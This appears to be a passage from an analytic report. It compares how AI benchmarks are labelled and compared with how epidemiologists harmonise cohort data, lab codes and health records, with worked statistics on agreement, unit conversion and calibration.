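However, weak correlations do not prove that a label is wrong. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate. "Safety" may be a similar composite, and Bean and colleagues report that most benchmarks measure composite phenomena. If a label covers a composite, the ontology should define the parts separately and link them to the whole with "is part of", and laboratories should compare scores only for the same part.

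### Using labels to test the labels

Supporters of ontologies can reply that explicit definitions make such disagreements visible. If one laboratory defines refusal as declining a request and another also counts safe partial answers, an analyst can see that their scores mean different things and check how much this matters. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the phenomenon, state what they exclude and measure its parts separately, which would supply information that a good ontology entry also needs.

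Desai and colleagues also needed labels in order to find the problems with them. To test whether a benchmark belongs under another label, they calculated

R = mean |ρ| with benchmarks under the proposed label − mean |ρ| with other benchmarks under the current label

where |ρ| is the size of the Spearman correlation, ignoring its sign. A positive R favours the new label. One benchmark they tested was BBQ, which looks for social bias with questions such as who is strong when a passage says only that Maria and John go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype, but it may also do so because it reasons badly. For BBQ's accuracy score, R was 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report with a new commercial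 model.

The same test supported the existing label of OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, so Desai and colleagues did not find fault with every label they examined. R was between −0.62 and −0.52 for the three alternatives they tried.

A third case is less convincing. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts people's incomes and scores worse the more its predictions differ by race and sex. R was 0.14 in favour of knowledge over bias. But Desai and colleagues chose this hypothesis after seeing the correlations they used to test it, so the result looks stronger than it is. The correlation with knowledge was also negative, possibly because models with more knowledge of real inequality make more unequal predictions. Relabelling the benchmark as a knowledge test would therefore mislead readers in the same way as our chemistry quiz, unless the ontology also recorded that models with more knowledge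 tend to score worse.

The reply is convincing for public benchmarks, where analysts can run many models and compare the results, although Desai and colleagues needed 53 models and about 1,050 hours of computing time on advanced graphics processors to do so. It is weaker for private tests of dangerous capabilities, which outsiders cannot run. If two government institutes each label a secret test "chemical weapons", the shared label shows which officials should talk to each other, but it gives no reason to treat the scores as equivalent.

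### How often people agree on a label

Definitions help only if people apply them consistently. Bean and colleagues had two reviewers assess each of 46 randomly chosen articles. Agreement varied greatly between questions:

| Question about the benchmark | Reviewers agreed | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Could the task plausibly measure the phenomenon? | 95.1% | 0.927 |
| Is the phenomenon a general ability or a specific application? | 61.0% | 0.220 |
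| Does the article define the phenomenon? | 53.7% | 0.073 |
| Is the definition widely agreed or contested? | 48.8% | 0.317 |
| Does the task resemble real use? | 31.7% | 0.146 |

The adjusted figure, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if reviewers chose every answer equally often at random. With P for the share of agreement and k for the number of possible answers, it is

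κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For the yes-or-no question of whether the article defines its phenomenon, k is 2, so κ is 2 × 0.537 − 1, or about 0.07. Even this may overstate how far agreement exceeded chance. Reviewers answered yes for 78.2% of all the articles, and two people who each said yes that often at random would agree about 66% of the time (0.782² + 0.218²). The reviewers agreed on 53.7%, which corresponds to 22 of 41 articles (five of the 46 were apparently left out of this count). With so few articles, the shortfall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reviewers agreed more often than they would have by answering at random.

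The second question is the closest to assigning a benchmark to a category in an ontology. The experts agreed on it 61% of the time, only slightly more than the 57% or so expected from random answers in the same proportions (about 71% "general" and 26% "specific"). They had written instructions and only two main categories, so an ontology with dozens of similar risks would probably be harder to apply.

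This disagreement also weakens Bean and colleagues' own figures. Most articles had only one main reviewer, so the share judged to define their phenomenon, 78.2%, could have been noticeably higher or lower with different reviewers. But the case for putting validity first does not depend on the exact percentage. If experts cannot agree on whether an article defines what it measures, its definition is too unclear to support a reliable label.

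People can agree well on other classification tasks. In Reuel and colleagues' study, two reviewers classified 730 recommendations from papers about evaluation and reached kappas of 0.865 to 0.895 on questions with a single answer. They used a different version of kappa and were not classifying benchmarks, so the result does not show that the subject labels in Evaluation Cards, most of which come from a language model, are reliable.

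Laboratories could handle uncertain labels as the Gene Ontology does, which gives each annotation a code for the type of evidence behind it, such as an experiment or a computer prediction. Each label on an AI benchmark could come with a note of whether the designers, a reviewer or a language model assigned it, and whether anyone has tested the label. The entry for BBQ accuracy would keep the designers' label, "bias", and add Desai and colleagues' finding that it ranks models more like a test of reasoning.

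## Pooling cohort studies that measured things differently

Epidemiologists often pool cohort studies, each of which follows a group of people for years, because one study may have too few participants to reveal a rare disease or a small effect. The studies seldom asked identical questions, so epidemiologists have spent decades deciding whether two studies that both recorded "smoking" recorded the same thing. Analysts can't go back twenty years to ask participants how much they drank, so they have to convert the answers they have. This is called retrospective harmonisation.

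Many of these projects follow guidelines from Maelstrom Research, a group at the McGill University Health Centre in Montreal. *Maelstrom Research guidelines for rigorous retrospective data harmonization* (Fortier, Raina and colleagues, 2016) is based on trial projects, workshops with more than 100 researchers, and a telephone survey of 34 projects that had pooled data. Respondents generally described sound methods, but only five of the 34 mentioned documenting the process and four mentioned checking the harmonised data. Some may have done both without saying so. Fortier and colleagues nevertheless added separate steps for checking the results and preserving them.

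### From a research question to a pooled dataset

The guidelines have six steps, numbered from zero. The right-hand column applies them to an invented project.

| Step | What the analysts do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Question | Define the population, exposure, comparison, outcome and timing | Do older people who smoke develop dementia more often than those who never smoked? |
| 1. Studies | Document each study's design and choose studies by explicit criteria | Cohorts that diagnosed dementia and asked about tobacco |
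| 2. Variables | Define the target variables, then judge whether each study can supply each one | Smoking status: current, former or never |
| 3. Processing | Check the original data and convert them | "Ex-smoker" becomes "former" |
| 4. Quality | Test the conversion rules and look for odd or contradictory values | Nobody who "never smoked" smokes ten cigarettes a day |
| 5. Preservation | Store the data, definitions, rules and decisions for other researchers | Publish the conversion scripts |

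The list of target variables is called the *DataSchema*. Each variable has a definition precise enough to settle doubtful cases. For body weight, the definition specifies the unit and whether self-reported weights count or only measured ones. A stricter definition makes the data more alike but excludes more studies, so the analysts must decide how much variation is acceptable for their question.

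They then judge each study's *harmonisation potential*, which is its ability to supply each target variable. *Data harmonization and federated analysis of population-based studies* describes this step in BioSHaRE, a European project with 96 target variables and eight studies. BioSHaRE accepted a weight only if a doctor, nurse or technician had measured it. A study could therefore fail because it had no data on weight or because it had only asked people what they weighed. Loosening the definition to include self-reported weights would allow only the second kind of study to qualify.

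Processing is often simple recoding, which all 34 surveyed projects used. Twenty-three also used statistical models, for example to convert scores between different memory tests. If a study cannot share its participants' records, the analysts can send its staff a conversion script to run themselves.

### Three records of smoking

Allegra, Lodico and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Standardized Data Collection to Improve Harmonization and Pooling*, assessed 18 Italian studies of dementia and cognitive decline. They called a match complete if a study's data yield the target variable exactly as defined, partial if the conversion loses information, and impossible if the data are absent or insufficient. Their target for smoking had three categories: current, former and never. Here is how those definitions apply to three of the studies:

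| Study | What it recorded | Conversion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet and cognition in southern Italy | Current, former or never smoker | Copy the categories | Complete |
| Heart conditions and dementia | Smoker or non-smoker | "Smoker" becomes "current"; "non-smoker" could be "former" or "never" | Partial |
| Diet and early-onset dementia | No smoking variable listed | None | Impossible |

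To use the second study, an analyst could merge former smokers with people who never smoked, but this can make smoking look less harmful even when every participant answered correctly. Suppose that dementia develops in 10% of people who never smoked, 12% of former smokers and 16% of current smokers. Current smokers then have 1.6 times the risk of people who never smoked. If half the merged group used to smoke, the group's risk is 11% and the ratio falls to 16/11, or about 1.45.

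Even the complete match may involve different definitions. Allegra and colleagues took theirs from the World Health Organization, which counts people as smokers only if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, and still counts them as current smokers for six months after they quit. Someone who quit three months ago would probably tick "former" on a questionnaire that did not explain this rule. An analyst would need the questionnaire's wording to know whether categories with the same names also have the same definitions.

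The ratings also depend on which variable the analysts want. If they only need to know whether a person smokes now, the second study becomes a complete match, provided that "smoker" meant a current smoker. Allegra and colleagues rated smoking as complete in five studies, partial in three and impossible in ten, although their table of definitions appears to show six studies with all three categories. Of the 18 studies, 15 recorded something about current smoking, so most of the "impossible" ones could probably have answered the simpler question. Some studies may have collected more detail than they reported, because the reviewers worked from published articles.

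### How often conversion succeeds

MINDMAP, a project on how cities affect the mental well-being and cognition of older people, is a much larger example. It combined six cohort studies from Canada and Europe, with 220,621 participants in ten groups. *Overview of retrospective data harmonisation in the MINDMAP project* (Wey, Doiron and colleagues, 2020) reports whether each target variable could be harmonised for every group and every round of data collection to which it applied. Harmonisation was complete in 5,144 of 8,165 cases (63.0%) and impossible in the rest.

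| Subject area | Target variables | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative information, such as dates | 13 | 100.0% |
| Physical environment | 1,599 | 78.6% |
| Physical measurements | 91 | 73.3% |
| Perceived health, quality of life and functional limits | 55 | 71.4% |
| Diseases | 31 | 68.0% |
| Social and economic background | 120 | 64.1% |
| Lifestyle | 190 | 53.7% |
| Cognition and psychological measures | 171 | 52.7% |
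| Medication and supplements | 15 | 45.7% |
| Social environment and relationships | 523 | 42.1% |
| Life events, beliefs and values | 33 | 26.4% |

The overall figure overstates how well the cohorts' own data matched. MINDMAP took most of its environmental variables from public sources and linked them to participants' addresses, so these variables did not depend on how a cohort had worded its questions. For the other variables, the share of complete matches was 53.3%. The share also varied between cohorts, from 34.7% in HUNT, a Norwegian cohort, to 80.6% in one of the Dutch cohorts.

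As a share of what the researchers originally wanted, the figure would be even lower than 53.3%, because they dropped a variable unless two groups, or two rounds within one group, could supply it. They also had no "partial" verdict, so a conversion that discarded detail still counted as complete. For example, the cohorts had used different well-being questionnaires, and the analysts reduced some scores to "case" or "not a case" using a cut-off. A participant whose score improves a great deal without crossing the cut-off looks unchanged in the pooled data.

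For some cognitive tests, they replaced each score x with

z = (x − x̄) / s

where x̄ is the average and s the standard deviation. If analysts calculate these within each cohort, every cohort has an average z of zero. They can still study whether people who score low for their own cohort have something in common, but no longer whether one country's older people do better than another's.

Data can be missing even when the match is complete. All ten groups could supply the education variable, but the value was missing for 42.5% of participants in HUNT.

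Maelstrom researchers took part in MINDMAP, so it is not an independent test of their guidelines. Researchers at the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare also followed the guidelines, with small changes, to combine 13 surveys from 1972 to 2017. *Experiences from the harmonization of Finnish national population-based health survey data* (Paalanen and Tolonen, 2021) describes this work, which should have been easier because the same institute ran all the surveys and had tried to keep its methods consistent.

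Physical measurements caused few problems. The number of blood pressure readings per person rose from one in 1972 to three in some later surveys, so the researchers averaged the first two wherever they could. They also corrected cholesterol values using the laboratory's known errors.

The questionnaires were harder to reconcile because Finnish life had changed. A question about the fat that households used for cooking had four possible answers in 1972 and nine in 2012, after new spreads and margarines reached the shops. The researchers reduced the answers to a yes-or-no variable for whether the household mainly used vegetable oil or another unsaturated fat. "No" covers households that cook with butter, those that use no fat, and those that don't cook at all. An analyst can therefore follow the spread of vegetable oil over 40 years, but cannot treat everyone in the "no" group as a butter user.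 Paalanen and Tolonen do not report what share of variables they harmonised. They do explain that every long-running survey has to choose between keeping a question unchanged to preserve the trend and updating it to describe present habits better.

### Agreeing on variables first

The Healthy Life Trajectories Initiative tried to avoid these losses through prospective harmonisation. Its four randomised trials, in Canada, China, India and South Africa, test whether supporting women before and during pregnancy, and their families afterwards, reduces childhood obesity. Each trial recruits 4,500 to 6,000 women and follows their children to age five. *Prospective harmonisation of four international randomised controlled trials* (Bergeron, Nechba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the teams met online from 2017 to 2021 and agreed on 1,962 core variables across ten rounds of data collection.

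About half the variables came from standard questionnaires, such as one for depression, and every trial that used these questionnaires had to copy them without changes. For the other variables, each team could write its own questions as long as it could convert the answers to the agreed format. *A guide for researchers seeking training in retrospective data harmonization* calls the first approach "stringent" and the second "flexible".

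Maelstrom's specialists compared the draft questionnaires, up to the birth of the child, with the agreed list of core variables. They checked each core variable in each trial and found an identical variable in 64.9% of cases and a convertible one in another 27.8%, for a total of 92.7%. An analysis of all four countries can use only the variables that every country can supply, and these made up 79.5% of the list. In the final pre-pregnancy questionnaires, each country could supply between 86.5% and 97.1% of the variables, and 77.2% were available in all four.

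The 77.2% isn't directly comparable with MINDMAP's 63.0%, because it counts variables available in every trial, whereas MINDMAP's figure counts individual judgements. The closest comparison is between the trials' 92.7% and MINDMAP's 53.3%, which excludes the linked environmental variables. Some of this gap probably reflects differences between the projects rather than the value of agreeing first. The four trials had a common purpose and design, while MINDMAP's cohorts began between 1984 and 2012 for separate purposes. The trials' figure is also based on questionnaires, before anyone could see how many women would leave answers blank.

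What still diverged had several causes:

- The teams admitted a variable to the core list if three of the four trials would collect it. They planned only 79.6% of the list for all four, so part of the shortfall was deliberate.
- South Africa used a different alcohol questionnaire and could not supply all the core variables on drinking.
- Some questions about COVID-19 had wording that did not fit the agreed definitions.
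- The specialists found some faults after a team had started collecting data, when it was too late to change the questions. In other cases the team preferred its own wording.

Agreeing on common measures meant giving up some local fit. A standard questionnaire had to be available in the right languages and validated in each population. Many did not meet these requirements, and a team that chose a version better suited to its own participants lost comparability with the others. The core list left out some topics entirely. The teams found no single measure of socioeconomic status that made sense in both rural India and Canada, and no measure of nutrition that suited all four countries. The omission of nutrition is serious because improving diet is one of the trials' aims. Bergeron and colleagues suggest that researchers might harmonise some of these data retrospectively. They do not measure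 whether the common questions worked less well locally than questions each team would have written itself.

### Good enough for which question?

Alcohol use was also hard to harmonize in a retrospective project with five Canadian pregnancy cohorts and 11,448 women. In *A harmonized analysis of five Canadian pregnancy cohort studies*, Schmidt, Wey and colleagues (2023) studied who drinks during pregnancy and whether it affects the birth. They hoped to use the amount, frequency and stage of pregnancy, but the cohorts' questions and timing differed too much, so the main variable was whether a woman had drunk any alcohol during pregnancy.

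Maelstrom's online catalogue, which Bergeron, Doiron and colleagues (2018) describe in *Fostering population-based cohort data discovery*, lists 14 alcohol variables in one round of the All Our Families cohort and 15 in one round of the APrON cohort. Yet the two cohorts share only one harmonised alcohol variable, the yes-or-no answer about drinking during pregnancy.

Schmidt and colleagues also created a variable for binge drinking, but had to accept two definitions. The Ontario Birth Study counted four or more drinks on one occasion, and the other cohorts with usable data counted five or more. The lower threshold should raise the Ontario figure. But only 0.8% of the women who answered there reported binge drinking, compared with 10.5% and 11.7% in two other cohorts, so something other than the definition must explain the low figure.

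The share of women who reported any drinking during pregnancy ranged from 3.6% to 49.9%. Some questionnaires made it hard to distinguish rare drinking from none, while others recorded even a single drink. Some explicitly included the weeks before a woman knew she was pregnant. The women's habits may have differed too, and there is no way to separate this from the effect of the questionnaires using the pooled data.

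Whether the yes-or-no variable is good enough depends on what the analyst wants to find out:

| Question | Is the variable good enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Are women who smoke more likely to drink during pregnancy? | Probably | Analysts can compare women who answered the same questionnaire |
| Is drinking more common in one cohort than in another? | No | The questionnaires differ in how much drinking they detect |
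| Does heavier drinking do more harm? | No | The variable has no amounts |

For the first question, Schmidt and colleagues used a model of roughly this form, where p is the probability that a woman in cohort c reports drinking:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_c + b₁ × smoking + b₂ × income + …

The term a_c gives each cohort its own baseline. When one questionnaire detects more drinking than another, a_c can account for the difference without distorting b₁, but only if the wording shifts the odds equally for smokers and non-smokers. Women who smoked during pregnancy had 2.8 times the odds of drinking. The strength of this association varied between cohorts, so 2.8 is best read as an average. The estimate uses only the 6,570 women in four cohorts who had complete data, or 57% of the original total.

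The same variable is of limited use for the third question. Schmidt and colleagues found no significant association between any drinking and premature birth. The estimated odds were 1.23 times as high for women who drank, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.63. But a woman who had one glass of wine is coded the same as one who drank every week, and earlier research suggests that the risk depends on the dose, so the result is weak evidence about heavy drinking. The binge-drinking variable is a closer measure of heavy drinking, but it does not distinguish one occasion from twenty, and its interval for premature birth was wider, from 0.84 to 2.07.

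If people understate their weight by 2 kg, a comparison between a study that asked people their weight and a study that weighed them will be off by 2 kg. Comparisons between heavier and lighter people within either study will be unaffected, as long as everyone understates by the same amount. Similarly, each of LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores can be compared with other models' scores from the same harness, but not with scores from the other harness.

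Epidemiologists call two variables "inferentially equivalent" if they convey the same information even though they were measured differently. *Harmonization-Information Trade-Offs for Sharing Individual Participant Data in Biomedicine* notes that what qualifies depends on the data and the subject of the study. A verdict of "complete" therefore applies to one target variable, defined for one purpose. Fortier and colleagues warn that analysts generally have to repeat the process when a new question arises. COSMIC, an international group of studies on memory and dementia, harmonises its data separately for each project. *A Map of the Initiatives That Harmonize Patient Cohorts Across the World* (Rodríguez-Laso, Rico-Uribe and colleagues, 2021) reports that COSMIC's largest project had 20 studies and only 16 harmonised variables.

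Researchers can make this repetition easier by recording more detail than their first question needs. Schmidt and colleagues recommend that future pregnancy cohorts ask for the number of drinks on each occasion. Analysts could then set the threshold for binge drinking at four, five or whatever number a later question requires.

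## Health records converted to a common data model

Hospitals and insurers hold records on far more people than any cohort study. Many of them convert these records once, before anyone has chosen a research question, into a *common data model*, which is a table structure and vocabulary shared by many institutions. One of the most widely used is OMOP, named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, a US drug safety project. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international collaboration, has since built a research network around it. In *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies*, Reich, Ostropolets and colleagues (2024) count 331 data sources in 34 countries, with 2.1 billion patient records, some of them duplicates.

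For each study, researchers write one analysis program and send it to the institutions, which decide whether to take part. Because every site uses the same tables and codes, the program can run unchanged at each. The sites return only summary results, such as an estimated risk and its uncertainty, and keep patients' records behind their own firewalls. AI laboratories could use the same arrangement for tests they cannot publish, if they stored their item-level results in a shared format.

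Other networks keep the original codes and reconcile them during each analysis, as *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* (2026) explains. This avoids converting records nobody will use, but researchers may have to reconcile the codes again for every study.

### A diagnosis and a blood test

A code is ambiguous unless the analyst knows which coding system it comes from. "C03" has five meanings across systems for drugs, parts of the body, procedures and conditions, according to *Assessing the Use of German Claims Data Vocabularies for Research*. OHDSI gives each code from 136 vocabularies its own identifier and chooses one *standard concept* for each meaning.

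One hospital may have recorded atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, as 427.31 and another as I48.91, using codes from two editions of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A third may have used G573000, from the Read codes. All three map to one standard concept from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary. The converted record keeps the original value and code beside the standard concept, so an analyst can check the conversion.

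Some codes need more than a simple replacement:

- One ICD-10 code covers both rheumatoid arthritis of the left wrist and the lung disease that can accompany it, so it becomes two concepts.
- "Old myocardial infarction" becomes "history of" with the heart attack as its value. Otherwise the heart attack would appear to have happened on the day of the visit.
- "No indigestion" gets no standard concept, because the model represents the absence of a condition by the absence of a record. A patient who went to another hospital for indigestion therefore looks like one who never had it.
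- A code with no suitable standard concept becomes concept 0, meaning unknown or undefined.

Laboratory tests also have units. The main vocabulary for the tests is LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes). Each LOINC code specifies six attributes, including the substance, the specimen and the kind of quantity. Here is the same blood sugar level as recorded by two hospitals. The first local name and its code come from *Encoding laboratory testing data* (2022), and the rest is invented.

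| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Local name | Glucose, pregnancy screen | GLU-B |
| Local result | 99 mg/dL | 5.5 mmol/L |
| LOINC code | 2339-0, glucose in blood by mass | 15074-8, glucose in blood by moles |
| Result in the agreed unit | 99 mg/dL | 99 mg/dL |

A mole of glucose weighs about 180 grams, so 1 mmol/L equals about 18 mg/dL. Both hospitals chose the right code, but an analyst who searches for only one code will miss the other hospital's patients. Someone has to group the two codes and convert the values. *Harmonizing measurement numeric values and units*, a thread on OHDSI's forum, describes a 2017 community proposal that every site convert each measurement to the same unit when it loads its data.

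### What goes missing in the mapping

Reich and colleagues report that OHDSI maps 66.8% of its source concepts to standard ones. Coverage of common diagnosis codes is much higher. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* found standard concepts for 97,126 of 99,130 codes in the US edition of ICD-10, or 98%.

The share of codes that map can also differ from the share of records they cover. Lin, Vreeman and colleagues (2011) measured both for laboratory tests at three institutions, after excluding local codes that were of no use to other institutions. At one, 90% of the codes mapped to LOINC, and these accounted for 99% of the results because the unmapped tests were rare. At a reference laboratory, which other institutions use for specialised tests, the figures were 73% and 79%.

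A mapping can cover most codes but lose detail. *Lost in transformation* (2026) examined 585 ICD codes for kidney disease and found that 95% mapped to Phecodes, which are broader groups of codes used for research. However, 46 of the 87 Phecodes combined at least three ICD codes, and one combined 51. Only 35% of the ICD codes mapped to SNOMED CT, mostly one to one. The gap between this 35% and OHDSI's 98% suggests that coverage depends heavily on which mapping table researchers use.

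Human mappers also disagree, mostly on the hard cases. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses* (2025), a program found equivalent concepts for 522 of 827 terms, and two people accepted every match. They mapped the other 305 terms by hand and differed on 139 (46%), which they resolved by discussion.

Language models speed up mapping but don't remove the need for people. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* (2026) tested a tool that suggests codes for hospital terms. The right code was among its top five suggestions for 92.6% of diagnoses and 93.6% of surgical procedures, but someone still had to recognise it. Staff spent about 75% less time on mapping and writing new concepts, but still mapped 70% of cases manually. Some hospital networks had exact matches for more than 94% of diagnoses, probably because they shared a record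 system and the tool could look up mappings that people had already made. A hospital with unfamiliar local terms would likely have fewer exact matches.

### Laboratories that choose different codes

Even when a test has a LOINC code, the code may be wrong. Lin, Vreeman and colleagues (2010), in *Correctness of Voluntary LOINC Mapping for Laboratory Tests in Three Large Institutions*, reviewed 884 mappings by hand. Four pointed to unrelated codes. Two of these came from one institution, which had mapped "EPI CELL-UR" (epithelial cells in urine) to the hormone epinephrine. Another 36 mappings had at least one wrong attribute, for a total error rate of 4.5%.

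That rate is probably too low. Local names often omitted the specimen, so the reviewers could not check it for 562 of the remaining 880 tests and did not count these as errors. Also, one of the three institutions was Regenstrief, which developed LOINC and would be expected to use it well.

*A Survey of LOINC Code Selection Practices* (2020) asked 1,916 US and Canadian laboratories for their codes for ten common tests. Only 90 replied. They supplied 275 codes, of which 54 (19.6%) were wrong, including two that did not exist, one of them "12345-1". The true error rate could be higher if careful laboratories were more likely to reply, or lower if laboratories that were having trouble were more likely to.

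Disagreement over codes is more common than error. *Encoding laboratory testing data* compared the codes used at five medical centres with those that the makers of their testing equipment recommended. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%), though a different code isn't always wrong. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, describes laboratories that used a general code for a blood-clotting test when a more specific one existed. The general code was not technically wrong, but a database would treat the two codes as different tests.

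The opposite problem is harder to detect. Stram, Gigliotti and colleagues (2020) note that two tests can correctly share a LOINC code and still give results that are not equivalent. Similarly, LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores share a benchmark name but are not equivalent.

### Repairing missing units

During the COVID-19 pandemic, US institutions pooled their records in the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C). The data were already in OMOP format, but many laboratory results had no unit. In *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022) repaired the data for 52 variables from 55 contributors. For each variable, they grouped similar concepts, chose one unit, wrote conversion formulas and had clinicians review them. They then applied the formulas and deleted values outside an accepted range.

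When a contributor had given no units at all for a test, they compared its values with everyone else's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F(x) is the share of values at or below x. Most glucose results are near 5 in mmol/L and near 100 in mg/dL, so at x = 30, F is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second, and D is close to 1. If a contributor's unlabelled values give a large D against one group and a small D against the other, the unit is fairly clear. A single weight of 100 could be in pounds or kilograms, but thousands of adults' weights would usually be enough to identify the unit.

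Bradwell and colleagues harmonised 88.1% of the values that had units and inferred units for 78.2% of the records that lacked them. Their method relied on all the sites' data being in one place. To use it in a network that shares only results, a site would first need summaries of the other sites' values. Central storage makes errors easier to find, but it requires institutions to give up control of patients' records.

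A newer project reports even better figures. In *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026) applied correction rules to 6.3 billion results from cancer patients, which raised the share with correct units from 73.1% to 99.7%. Both work for ConcertAI, which owns the database.

Their rules use the size of a value to decide whether to convert it or correct only its unit. Glucose should be in mg/dL and between 40 and 400. If a record has 0.1 g/dL, multiplying by 1,000 gives a plausible 100 mg/dL. If it has 100 g/dL, the same conversion gives an impossible 100,000 mg/dL, so the program assumes that someone left out the "m" and changes only the unit.

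The 99.7% measures agreement with ConcertAI's own table of units and ranges, which the program also uses to accept or reject corrections. It is not an error rate against the original laboratory reports, although Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson did check that corrected values had a similar distribution to values known to be correct. The range rule can also fail for the sickest patients. A glucose level of 600 mg/dL is a real emergency, but the program would not correct its unit because the value lies outside the range. N3C's deletion rule carries a similar risk if a range is too narrow.

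Publishing the rules at least lets others find mistakes in them. The paper gives three different LOINC codes for glucose by mass in blood and also uses one of them for platelets. A sample of its conversion table multiplies g/L by 1 instead of 100 to get mg/dL.

### One analysis on ten databases

Coding and unit errors might have little effect on overall conclusions. Reich and colleagues say that experiments comparing OMOP data with the original records have so far found only minimal effects. But these experiments compare two versions of the same database, so they don't show whether different databases agree with each other.

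In *Evaluating the Impact of Database Heterogeneity on Observational Study Results*, part of the OMOP project, Madigan, Ryan and colleagues (2013) ran the same analyses on ten databases for 53 pairs of a drug and a possible outcome, and estimated the relative risk for each. A relative risk of 2 means that the outcome is twice as common with the drug, and 1 means no difference. They used both a cohort design, which compares people who take the drug with people who don't, and a self-controlled case series, which compares periods on and off the drug in the same person.

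| Results for a drug–outcome pair across databases | Cohort design | Self-controlled design |
|---|---|---|
| Range from significantly lower to significantly higher risk | 11 (21%) | 19 (36%) |
| Agree on direction and significance | 9 (17%) | 5 (9%) |
| Neither | 33 (62%) | 29 (55%) |

So for between a fifth and a third of the pairs, a researcher could have published evidence of either harm or protection, depending on which database they used. Madigan and colleagues observe that researchers always name their database in their papers but do not discuss why they chose it.

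Chance explains only a small part of these reversals. If a drug has no effect and the statistics are valid, each database has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in each direction. The probability that ten independent databases include at least one of each is

1 − 2 × 0.975¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.046

That would produce about two reversals among 53 pairs, compared with the 11 and 19 they found. The low rates of complete agreement are less worrying, because a real effect can go undetected in a database with too few patients.

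A more recent study, *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (2026), had a similar result when it compared four databases on 162 drug–outcome pairs with known answers. For 33.5% of the pairs, all four databases agreed on whether there was a warning sign. Among the 51 pairs with enough data in every database, they agreed on 46.0%. Counting a warning only if it appeared in all four databases gave few false alarms but caught just 13% of the real harms.

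A common data model leaves this variation because it changes how institutions store their records, but not whom they treat or what they write down. Madigan, Stang and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies*, describe several differences that remain after conversion:

- Insurance claims contain diagnoses that justify a payment. A code may refer to a disease that the doctor was testing for and ruled out.
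- Claims show which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, while hospital records often show only what a doctor prescribed. Neither shows what the patient swallowed.
- US patients often have separate records with several providers, so each database may hold only part of a person's history.
- Doctors give drugs to people who are already ill. Stomach-acid drugs can appear to cause bleeding because doctors prescribe them for symptoms that may be early signs of it.

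The first difference can distort a relative risk. If 2% of people on a drug have a bleed and 1% of other people do, the relative risk is 2. If another 2% of each group have codes for suspected bleeds that doctors ruled out, the apparent risks are 4% and 3%, and the relative risk falls to 1.33. This error can occur even when every code is mapped correctly to the standard concept for bleeding.

### Questions with known answers

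OHDSI's researchers try to measure this remaining error with *negative controls*. These are pairs of a treatment and an outcome that almost certainly have no causal connection, so the true relative risk is 1. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes a comparison of two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, in which one control was ingrown nails. The researchers run the same analysis on the controls as on the real question. If the controls' estimated relative risks are consistently above 1, something other than the drug is raising them.

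The results for all the controls provide an average error μ and a spread σ, both on a logarithmic scale. The researchers then use these to *calibrate* the real result. With s for its ordinary standard error, the test statistic changes from log(RR)/s to

z = (log(RR) − μ) / √(s² + σ²)

*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (2026) shows how much calibration can matter. Before calibration, ten of its 22 negative controls were significant at a strict threshold, where chance alone should have produced about 0.14. None were significant afterwards, partly because the same controls determined the correction. The paper's published figures imply a μ of about 0.023 and a σ of about 0.075. With those values, a hypothetical result with a relative risk of 1.15 and a standard error of 0.04 would go from a z of 3.5, which looks conclusive, to 1.4,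 which is not significant.

The average error can differ between databases. In a study of antibiotics and damage to the aorta, *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, the negative controls averaged 1.31, 1.21 and 1.18 in three US databases. A harmless drug would therefore, on average, have an uncalibrated estimate of 1.31 in the first database and 1.18 in the third, which would look like different amounts of harm.

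OHDSI builds these checks into LEGEND, a programme that uses standard methods to compare many treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure and depression across several databases. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (2018) tested whether calibration makes results from different databases agree more closely, using 2,570 treatment comparisons in four databases. It measured disagreement with I², roughly the share of variation between estimates that sampling error does not explain. I² was below 0.25 for 58% of comparisons before calibration and 83% after.

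That improvement does not necessarily mean that the estimates moved closer together. For k databases,

I² = max(0, (Q − (k − 1)) / Q)

where Q adds up the squared distance of each estimate from the average, divided by its squared standard error. Take four log relative risks of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.05. Q is 8 and I² is 0.63. If calibration adds a σ of 0.075 to the uncertainty, Q falls to about 2.5 and I² to zero, even if none of the estimates has moved. Calibration can remove real bias, but it can also make databases "agree" by admitting that each one knows less. The wider intervals are more honest, though they may be too wide to help a doctor choose a drug.

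Calibration also needs enough data. *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease* (2025), a study across OHDSI databases, included two databases with fewer than 1,000 patients on the drug. These databases had too few usable negative controls to show clearly whether their results were biased.

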